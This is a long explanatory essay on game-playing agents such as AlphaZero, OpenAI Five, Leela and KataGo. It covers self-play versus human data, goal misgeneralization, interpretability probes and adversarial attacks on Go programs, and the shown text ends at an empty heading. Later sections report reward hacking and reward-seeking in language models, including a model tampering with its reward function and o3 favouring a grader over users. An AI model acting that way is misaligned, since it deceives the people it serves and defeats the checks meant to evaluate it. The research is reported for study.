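The most obvious problem with comparing these agents is that they used different amounts of computing power. DreamerV3 trained on a single graphics processor, while AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games. AlphaZero was also the only one to search ahead during training, so its success without human data might owe as much to search as to self-play. The Minecraft agents had different controls, and that difference alone could determine whether random play ever finds a log.

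The ablations were also far shorter than the full projects. An aid that is indispensable in a two-day run might only save time in a run of two hundred days. Berner and his co-authors write that they settled many details of their system, some of them large, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, because full ablations would have cost too much.

Two experiments would do more to settle the question than comparing rows. The first would train a StarCraft agent without human data for as long as the full AlphaStar league trained. The second would train DreamerV3 with its usual controls but reward it only for obtaining the diamond. The theory predicts that the second would fail, but it gives much less basis for predicting the result of the first.

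### Fitting in with people

Human data has uses beyond exploration. In the full version of Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres and can make little progress without temporary allies. In the "no-press" form, they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. A unit can support another player's attack only if its support order names the exact move that player makes.

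Bakhtin and his co-authors also trained DORA from scratch on this version. If all seven players are equally good, each scores 14.3% on average. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent trained on human games, scored 11%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. One DORA among six copies from a separate training run scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run supplied the six.

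DORA had evidently learned to play well with copies of itself. Most likely, each training run produced its own conventions about whom to support and where to attack, so a player who doesn't share them gets no help.

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that self-play offers no such guarantee in games that involve cooperation, even with infinite computation. In its clearest example, agents that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

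Their agent, Diplodocus, learns through self-play but models the players as people who prefer human moves to varying degrees. After enough rounds of search, the probability of an action a approaches

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where τ is a policy cloned from human games, Q is the action's expected score, and λ sets how strongly the player keeps to human habits. Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, but B's expected score is higher by 0.1. A player with λ = 0.1 picks B 23% of the time, and one with λ = 0.01 picks it almost always. Diplodocus plans for a mixture of such players, while usually choosing its own moves with a much smaller λ. It can then exploit good moves that people overlook without expecting its allies to find them too.

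The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people. One version of Diplodocus averaged 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but the gap between the two agents is large.

Human games helped less when no penalty kept the agent close to human play during later training. An agent that started from a cloned policy and then trained without the λ term scored 15% against a mixed group of other agents, compared with 28% for the tournament winner, and drifted away from human play as training went on. AlphaStar also ended up weaker without such a penalty. A StarCraft agent could in principle rediscover the strategies it had lost, but an agent that plays only with copies of itself has no way to find out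 which conventions people use.

### Experience or human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future agents will learn mostly by acting and observing the results. They say that AI systems are running out of useful human data and that imitation can't take these systems far beyond what people already know.

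AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence from games for this view. AlphaStar supports part of it too, because it started from human data but reinforcement learning took it far beyond what imitation had achieved.

The main challenge comes from research on language models. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu report that researchers disagree about whether rewards for correct answers add new abilities or mostly make a model more consistent at what it could already do. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yue and others, in which models trained this way rarely solved problems that the original model couldn't solve even with many attempts. On that reading, experience works so well because pretraining on human text already lets the model find the right answer in some of its attempts.

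The puzzle experiment suggests that the two camps may be observing the same process on either side of a threshold. Below the threshold of successful groups, reinforcement learning only strengthened the model's existing habits. Above it, the same algorithm taught the model a skill it had almost never shown. Some runs that had only strengthened old habits learned the new skill with more training, so failure under one training budget is weak evidence that a model can't learn a skill from experience. But rarer skills need much more training. For a switch ten times rarer than the 1-in-232 case, the researchers estimate that a 50% chance of success would take about 40 times their standard budget.

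## What it means to pursue a win, and what play reveals

It is natural to say that AlphaZero tries to win at chess. That could mean any of four things:

1. AlphaZero trained on a reward for winning.
2. In familiar games, it acts as if it were maximising its chance of winning.
3. Something inside it represents winning, and it chooses its moves for that reason.
4. It would still seek the win if the usual signs of winning pointed somewhere else.

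None of these guarantees the next. DeepMind trained one version of AlphaStar without human data, using a reward based on wins and losses. It stayed weaker than StarCraft's Very Easy bot and hardly acted as if it were maximising its chance of winning.

A program could play chess perfectly by looking up its moves in a table that lists the best move for every position. Nothing in the program would represent winning, because the table only pairs positions with moves. Whoever compiled the table, though, would have had to work out which side wins.

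A program can also have a poor representation of winning. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning after each possible move and picks the move with the highest estimate, but the estimate depends mostly on who has more pieces. The side with more pieces usually wins, so the program does well in ordinary games. If an opponent offers a queen as bait, the program takes it, and its estimate goes up even though the capture leads to checkmate against it. The program chose the capture in order to win, but it relied on the piece count to judge whether it would.

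A long record of victories therefore supports only the claim about familiar games. A stronger claim needs either a situation in which winning and some other aim lead to different moves, or evidence from inside the network.

### What a reward does to an agent

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that people too readily assume a trained agent is trying to get reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Turner argues that most agents trained by reinforcement learning will not become reward optimizers.

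The argument starts from the update rule, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If none of those computations involved the button, the update cannot strengthen any thought about the button. The robot may later learn that presses change its behaviour, but its training has given it no reason to seek them.

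One objection is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If agents get reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks the goal or the reward. Turner also gives the example of evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who want many other things.

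Reinforcement learning theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems rely on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as the agent trying every action often enough. An agent that never tries a very rewarding action doesn't learn to prefer it, much as a person who never takes a drug doesn't become addicted to it.

*Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between the states an agent steers toward and the measure of success that shapes it during learning. People steer and learn at the same time, while an agent whose training has ended only steers.

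OpenAI Five's finished policy, which received no reward, fits this description. It may still have had a representation of winning, but the existence of a win reward isn't enough to establish whether it did.

### Search is a different case

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO. In the essay, Turner also grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent, would maximise reward, because by definition it works out which actions will bring the most reward and takes them.

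Like AIXI, an agent that searches over predicted outcomes uses a measure of success in every choice. AlphaZero only partly fits this description, because it uses the exact result only when a simulation reaches the end of a game. Otherwise it uses v, the network's estimate of the result.

How one describes AlphaZero depends on which of these matters more. On one view, the network is only a shortcut. A large enough search would reach the end of every line, and the exact results would correct any mistake in v, so the system would aim only at the result of the game. On the other view, no real search comes close to that. In most positions nearly all the evaluations come from the network, so the program picks moves that lead to whatever the network has learned to rate highly, which might be winning or things that usually come before a win.

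A thought experiment separates the two. In it, a fully trained AlphaZero keeps the same network, but one changed line in its chess simulator means that a player who is checkmated wins.

In the opening, no simulation gets near checkmate, so every evaluation comes from the old network, and the program develops its pieces and attacks the enemy king as before. Once the search can reach checkmate, the simulations start returning results with the opposite sign, and the program avoids the mate it has been preparing all game.

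Suppose it has two moves. One keeps up a crushing attack, in positions that the network values at 0.9. The other gives away the queen, in positions valued at −0.8. Let f be the share of simulations after either move that reach an actual checkmate, and suppose the side that is ahead always delivers it. Under the reversed rule the average values are

- keep attacking: 0.9 × (1 − f) − f
- give away the queen: −0.8 × (1 − f) + f

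If f is zero, attacking looks far better than giving away the queen. The two are equal when f is about 0.46, and above that the program gives the queen away. A larger search reaches more endings, so the switch would come earlier in the game.

The program therefore searches for moves that lead to whatever the simulator counts as a win. Beyond the depth of its search, it favors positions that led to wins in the past. Under the normal rules, both tendencies lead to the same moves, so we can't distinguish them by watching ordinary games.

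The same change would have no effect on OpenAI Five. If the rules made the team that lost its ancient the winner, the finished policy would still destroy the enemy's ancient. DreamerV3 would also play as before, because its actor doesn't use the predicted rewards when it plays. Both agents would need more training under the new rule to behave differently.

### Winning by half a point

Go is a natural test of what a program pursues, because a player can aim either to win or to win by a large margin. AlphaGo and its successors learned from results that did not record the margin. Suppose one move leads to a win in 90% of games, by ten points on average, and another leads to a win in 97%, by a point and a half. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the second move, which looks like a mistake to a person counting points.

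Commentators saw moves of this kind throughout the match with Lee Sedol. In the first game, a professional called AlphaGo's 80th move "slack". In *Four More Games*, Kierulf wondered whether the program already rated its position as winning and was removing the remaining risks in that part of the board. In *AlphaGo LSD*, Irpan (2016) gave a similar explanation for moves in the second game that seemed to give up points for nothing.

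A move that gives up points can also be an ordinary blunder, and the board alone doesn't show which it is. Fan, Gu and Zhou had better evidence for *Renewal*, their commentary on the fifth game, because they could see AlphaGo's own estimates of its chance of winning. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its stones die, although many commentators had already found a continuation that would have given Lee serious trouble. AlphaGo's estimate barely moved. It then gained a large area at the bottom of the board, where the dead stones turned out to help, and its estimate rose above 70% by move 68 and was 92% at move 144.

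Those figures make it unlikely that the program had overlooked the loss of the group, but they don't show that the sacrifice was right. Fan thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game then.

All of Lee's games ended in resignation, so nobody counted a final margin. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the program takes the most certain path to victory, regardless of the margin. Okun, reporting from the event, likewise wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke get that close.

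The half-point win is good evidence that AlphaGo was not playing for points. Scoring more points usually goes with winning, but in AlphaGo's training a win by half a point counted exactly as much as a win by fifty. The program therefore saw enough cases where extra points made no difference to the result to learn to distinguish points from victory. The half-point win doesn't rule out that AlphaGo was following some other sign of victory that had always coincided with winning.

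### A hundred moves too many

In chess, the equivalent of a small margin is a slow win. Without a discount, the reward is the same whether checkmate comes in five moves or in a hundred. Once a program is winning easily, many moves leave its chance of winning close to 100%, so the search has almost no basis for choosing between them.

Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's method, tended to win slowly. *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes a match between Leela and Stockfish in which the programs played each opening twice, swapping colours. In seven of these pairs White won both games, so each program won once from the same opening. Stockfish took 62 moves on average to win these games, and Leela took 134. With a discount of 0.99 per move, a win after 62 moves would have been worth 0.54 and one after 134 moves 0.26, but Leela's reward for a win was the same regardless of length.

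To deal with this, Leela Chess Zero's developers added an output to the network that predicts how much longer the game will last. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for this "moves left head". The search could use it to choose the shorter of two winning routes, which the developers hoped would reduce "shuffling", or moving pieces back and forth without making progress. They also planned to use it when generating training games, so that later networks would learn to shuffle less even without it. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), a paper on how Leela plays endgames, lists this output among the features that the original AlphaZero lacked.

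We can infer less about what a program pursues from shuffling than from the half-point win. AlphaGo apparently gained safety when it gave up points, so we can infer that it was trading one for the other. Leela gained nothing by delaying. A program might be indifferent to delay because it cared only about the result, or because it had learned many good habits but not the habit of finishing quickly.

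### When the reward and the win disagree

OpenAI Five trained on many rewards besides winning, so its play could have been aimed at winning or at those other rewards. Berner and colleagues, who designed it, ask whether an agent that attacks a tower plans to destroy it or is just dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

One example is the agents' habit of sending all five heroes down one lane. The designers attributed it to short-term reward, since a group of five can win an early fight and collect the gold and experience. That is plausible, and early versions of the agent did prioritize large fights over gathering resources. They won in under 20 minutes if the fights went well, and otherwise tended to lose games that often lasted more than 45 minutes.

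But the final agent also relied heavily on group fights, and it beat the world champions. By then it pressed its advantage when ahead, and avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. An agent trying to win might well behave like this, but so might one only collecting the shaped rewards, because losing a fight also reduces those rewards. Berner and colleagues say that the style of play is hard to analyse rigorously and was probably influenced by the shaped reward.

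While investigating a failed attempt to modify the network, a member of the team accidentally discovered that setting 128 of its parameters to zero made it stronger. The parameters were left over from an early experiment with team spirit. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one, but its shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never produced the improvement.

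The reward table makes that explanation credible. If a win earns 5 and a loss earns −5, raising the win rate from 50% to 55% raises the average reward by 0.5 (leaving out the separate reward for the ancient). Early in the game, a single last hit on a creep earns about 0.4. A change that won more games but made each hero miss a last hit or two could therefore leave the average reward about the same, and training would not favor it.

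This is only one observation, and the designers did not know why zero should be a good value for those parameters. Any imperfect agent could also be improved somehow. But the win rate rose without the shaped reward rising, which shows that the two objectives still differed after months of training. At least in this direction, training had optimised the shaped reward and missed some wins the agent could have had.

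### Winning as a person would

AlphaStar's reward for a game's result depended only on whether it won, but its training also penalised it for departing from human play. Its interface let it select any combination of its units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, and target places outside its camera view more accurately. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit the human prior.

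An agent that pursued only winning would have no reason to leave a useful ability unused. AlphaStar is better described as pursuing wins by roughly human means, which is close to what its training objective specified. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the extra abilities may have given it little advantage, or it may have tried them so seldom that it never learned whether they helped. The KL penalty makes the second explanation more likely.

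Training pushed AlphaStar toward human play, so its humanlike moves are no evidence that it had human reasons for making them.

### After the first diamond

The Minecraft agents have no opponent to beat, so the corresponding question is whether they were seeking diamonds. One approach is to ask what each agent would do after finding a diamond.

For DreamerV3, the first diamond is the last item that earns a reward. After that, only small changes in health affect its return, and its entropy bonus favours varied actions. It found a diamond in about one episode in 250, so it had very little practice at playing on afterwards. If it kept digging, it could have been seeking more diamonds, but it could equally have been repeating the habit that led it to the first. Wandering off might mean that it had been working through the list of rewarded items, or only that the situation was unfamiliar.

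The VPT agent had a reason to continue after getting a diamond, because its milestone list set no limit on diamonds or diamond pickaxes. Yet it seldom went on to make the pickaxe. It may have lacked interest, or it may have run out of time, since the pickaxe takes three diamonds and the agent had only ten minutes.

A better test would start the VPT agent with three diamonds, two sticks and a crafting table, which is everything the pickaxe requires. An agent that sought the pickaxe would make it at once, while one that had learned to go through the list would start by chopping down a tree. Success would be much more informative than failure, which would be hard to interpret because the agent would never have seen such an inventory at the start of a game.

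Dreamer 4's aim depends on its prompt. The people who wrote the list of prompts chose diamonds as the final aim, so the last prompt is to keep mining them. If the researchers replaced that prompt with the one for logs, the agent would presumably go back to cutting down trees.

### The boat and the coin

Two simpler games show more clearly how an agent can miss what its designers intended. In the first, the reward was wrong, and in the second, the reward was right but the agent learned something else.

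CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) explains that the researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

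DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Potential-based shaping removes this risk. Circling earned more of this reward than racing did, so the agent was correct to learn to circle.

Hitting targets had earned the boat reward, so training made hitting targets more likely. The experiment doesn't show that the boat was pursuing the score itself. Testing that would require separating the score from the targets, for instance by leaving the targets in place and awarding the points elsewhere.

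CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When they then placed it at random in each level, the trained agent often ran straight past it to the end of the level. Similarly, in a maze game, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

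This experiment is a real instance of Turner's red object example. As long as the coin was always at the end, running right and seeking the coin earned identical rewards, so training on that reward could not favour either one.

How often such an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it is seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but nearly all of this apparent success came from bumping into coins on the way. A program that only moved right, jumping or ducking at random, got the coin in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the 3.63-point difference.

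More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. Di Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Even this small change meant that an agent that ran for the wall would miss some of its rewards.

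Self-play may teach a network to distinguish winning from the cues that usually accompany it, much as moving the coin in CoinRun taught agents to distinguish the coin from its usual location. If a chess network relies too much on counting pieces, a copy of it can profit by sacrificing a piece for an attack, and the resulting losses train the network to distinguish having more pieces from winning. This only corrects cues that one of the copies learns to exploit. If a cue never misled the program in 44 million games of self-play, those games would not have taught it to distinguish that cue from winning.

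### Language models and their graders

The alternatives to the win discussed so far are things inside the game, such as gold, territory or the right-hand wall. Turner's essay considers a different possibility, that an agent seeks the reward itself. This possibility is hard even to formulate for OpenAI Five, whose observations contain heroes and buildings but nothing about a training process. Language models are different because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

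Turner has since taken account of this in a follow-up on the website TurnTrout, withdrawing one of the original arguments, that an agent would form other aims long before it had any concept of reward. Reward optimisation now seems more likely to Turner than it did in 2022, but Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, a model given the chance to tamper with its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

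The follow-up also distinguishes seeking reward from finding unintended solutions, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The boat in the lagoon is an example of an unintended solution. Turner points out that a model may choose an action because it brings reward without tampering with anything, and that researchers lacked a reliable test for this motive because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

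Højmark and colleagues propose a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). If a model adopts a coding style after researchers convince it that its grader prefers that style, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might assume that the user likes the style too. The researchers therefore train the model to believe that the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants another, using synthetic documents that present these claims as facts. They then check whose preference the model follows.

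They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The test uses the same strategy as moving the coin, and it provides more direct evidence of reward-seeking than a high score could. It doesn't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or had learned that doing a task well means meeting a grader's wishes.

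*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical account of how such traits spread. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. Turner's 2022 essay had raised the same possibility, that solving mazes and writing sonnets have little in common except the reward. Each AlphaZero network played only one game, so its training lacked the variety that would favour such strategies over habits that worked only in chess.

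## Evidence from inside the networks and from hostile opponents

Ordinary games seldom show whether an agent works out how to win or relies on habits that usually lead to a win. For more evidence, researchers can examine the numbers a network computes while choosing a move, or train an opponent to look for the agent's weaknesses.

### What a probe can read

When a network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can train a small predictor, called a probe, on these activations to find out what information they contain, without changing the network.

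McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed an AlphaZero chess network for more than a hundred human concepts. For a concept with a numerical value, such as the safety of the king, the probe's prediction was

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where the z's are the 16,384 activations of one layer, and the probe learned the w's and b from 100,000 positions in human games. A penalty on the weights kept the probe simple, so that it couldn't do much chess thinking of its own. The researchers also trained probes on the raw board, to check what the network's computation had added.

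A probe on the tenth of 20 layers predicted Stockfish 8's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. Other probes detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and were more accurate in deeper layers.

McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict v, the network's estimate of the result. Early in training, the count of pieces predicted v best, and king safety and mobility became important only much later. At that early stage, AlphaZero was a little like the imagined program that takes a queen offered as bait. With further self-play, its estimate came to depend on more than material.

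All this is evidence about the network's ability to judge a chess position, not about any goal. A probe also can't establish that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose one activation holds the number of White's pawns, but every later layer gives it a weight of zero. A probe would read the number perfectly, although no move depends on it. A probe may also detect something that only tends to accompany the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation.

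Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, and describes a method for extracting new concepts from the network. Four leading grandmasters then studied these concepts.

### OpenAI Five's forecasts

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI attached small networks, similar to probes, to their Dota 2 agent's memory. They trained these networks to predict whether the team would win and whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building.

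Training divided each game into half-minute pieces. In the last piece, the win predictor learned from the actual outcome, 1 or 0. In every earlier piece, it learned from its own prediction at the end of the piece, so information about the result spread backwards through the game. The designers trained the building predictors in the same way, but discounted distant events with a horizon of two minutes. The building predictors' outputs are not true probabilities, because an attack that is certain but far off gets a low number.

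In the first game against OG, the win forecast dropped at about five minutes, when OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession. At about 18 minutes, it killed three of the human players' heroes in a row and advanced down the middle of the map, and the forecast reached 95%.

The building forecasts also followed events closely. When two heroes attacked a tower, their forecasts rose. The forecasts fell back to zero when human players chased the heroes away, and creeps finished off the tower half a minute later. All five heroes attacked another tower, but most then left to chase defenders, and their forecasts dropped.

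The building predictors only partly answer the designers' question of whether an agent attacking a tower plans to destroy it. They could not influence the agent's training, so the information was in its memory for some other reason. But a spectator can also guess that a hero standing next to a damaged tower will help destroy it, so a forecast of what the agent will do isn't necessarily a plan. Berner and colleagues only read the forecasts and did not alter the memory behind them to see whether the heroes acted differently.

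One part of the system, the program that chose heroes, was designed to win. Teams take turns choosing heroes before a match, but OpenAI had trained its agent only on randomly chosen ones. OpenAI therefore computed the predicted chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups and wrote the program to pick the hero with the best worst-case result. In the game against OG, the agent's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the humans' first choice.

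A hand-written program chose the heroes that maximised the predicted chance of winning, and a network then played them. That network had been rewarded in training for gold, kills and towers as well as wins, and it didn't need the win forecast to play. The forecast also reflected the agent's own abilities. For example, it undervalued the hero Earthshaker because the agent handled one of that hero's spells badly.

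### Changing one square in Leela

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the activations that carry it and observing the output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They removed the search that normally looks ahead and studied only the network that proposes moves, which plays at a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

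The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each solution has at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the second move will land should affect its choice of the first move.

In this test, called activation patching, the researchers run the network on a puzzle and on an altered copy with, for example, a piece moved or removed. They choose alterations that change Leela's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network. They then rerun the original puzzle, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered copy.

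When they did this in a late middle layer to the square of the player's next move, the average effect was enough to lower the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's own, would have lowered it only to about 37%. They also found a single connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting it would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. A probe identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one on an untrained network.

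*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer solutions and found weak traces of the seventh move. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave about equal chances. Disrupting a later square in one line often made Leela favour the other, as one would expect if it compares the two. Cruz cautions that the results don't show whether Leela is really planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

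These interventions show that Leela uses information about future moves, which probes alone don't show. But looking ahead is a skill rather than a goal, and a network trained to lose as quickly as possible would need it just as much.

### Checkmates found and then dropped

Leela sometimes finds a winning move and doesn't play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) connected the network's output stage to each intermediate layer to see which move it would have chosen if the computation had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the correct move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

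The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, by the tests Jenner and colleagues had used. The correct first move usually gave check or captured something, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves, so they shifted the activations of one late layer in a direction that reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before.

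This result bears more directly on whether the agent has winning as a goal than the look-ahead experiments do. An agent that chose moves because they win should not discard a checkmate it has found. The preference for safe moves looks like a habit that usually accompanies winning, but here it makes the agent pass up a win.

Leela probably has this habit because such positions were too rare in training for the network to learn the exception. The objective was not wrong, since the search that produces Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move when the researchers ran it on these puzzles.

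Another possible explanation is that the last layers discount brilliant sacrifices because such moves often turn out to be wrong, losing the game when the calculation behind them is faulty. These layers improve play overall, since the last layer alone raises the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268 in the researchers' tournament. On this explanation, Leela still chooses moves for their chance of winning but gives too little weight to its own look-ahead.

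Leela's estimate of the result was more reliable than its choice of move. When the researchers gave it the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen, it rated the correct one higher in 97.0% of cases. The full program makes such comparisons when it searches, and with enough search it solves the puzzles. The network that proposes moves doesn't receive those later positions as input.

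### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked targets. The boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent was a network with a memory that it updated three times before each move, and it had no search or world model.

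For each square, the researchers trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it began.

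The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. In 200 specially built levels, the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and it normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never step here" to the agent's memory along the short path, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in about 30% of attempts. Redirecting a box in the same way worked in 56% to 81% of attempts.

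The arrows therefore guide the agent, which is much better evidence of planning than OpenAI Five's building forecasts. They also give a little evidence about its goal, because the routes end at targets and the agent works backward from them. But every training level required putting boxes on targets, so an agent with a different goal that was always met by finishing the level would have had to make the same plans.

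### A ring of stones

A hostile opponent can lead a chess or Go program into positions that self-play seldom or never produced. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such adversaries against KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. The adversary could query KataGo's network while planning its moves, but otherwise had to play by the ordinary rules. It trained only on its own turns in games against KataGo.

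The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to end the game early while the score favoured the adversary. The researchers blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The second adversary exploited a different weakness.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group with some of the adversary's stones inside. It then gradually surrounds the ring while KataGo plays elsewhere, and captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

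More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations, it would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary loses even to amateurs at ordinary Go.

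People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and beat a top KataGo bot online in more than 90% of games, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would hardly ever lose. Others have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way.

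### Defences that held only against the old attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced the type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the usual type was to blame, and cyclic attacks beat that program too. The table shows how new attacks fared against the first two defences:

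| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
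| Nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, from a new adversary | 512 | 81% |

The "gift" attack, which was new, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recapturing.

A person sees the different rings as the same trick and can avoid them all about equally easily, but KataGo seems to have learned to defend only against particular versions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because neither copy might ever exploit the other's misjudgement. These results are from 2024, and later versions of KataGo may have done better.

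### Few losses in public

OpenAI also let the public look for weaknesses. OpenAI Five played 7,257 public games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games to 29 of them. Its 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

Some teams must have won more than once, which suggests that they had found a way of winning they could repeat. The number of losses isn't enough to tell whether the agent misjudged those games or was collecting rewards that no longer led to a win.

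A low count also doesn't mean that an agent has no serious weakness. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring until they trained a program to look for weaknesses. AlphaStar's anonymous online games are even less informative because opponents had no chance to study it, as its designers acknowledged. But AlphaStar had at least trained against exploiters, which KataGo's ordinary self-play did not include.

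### Misjudging a win or following its signs

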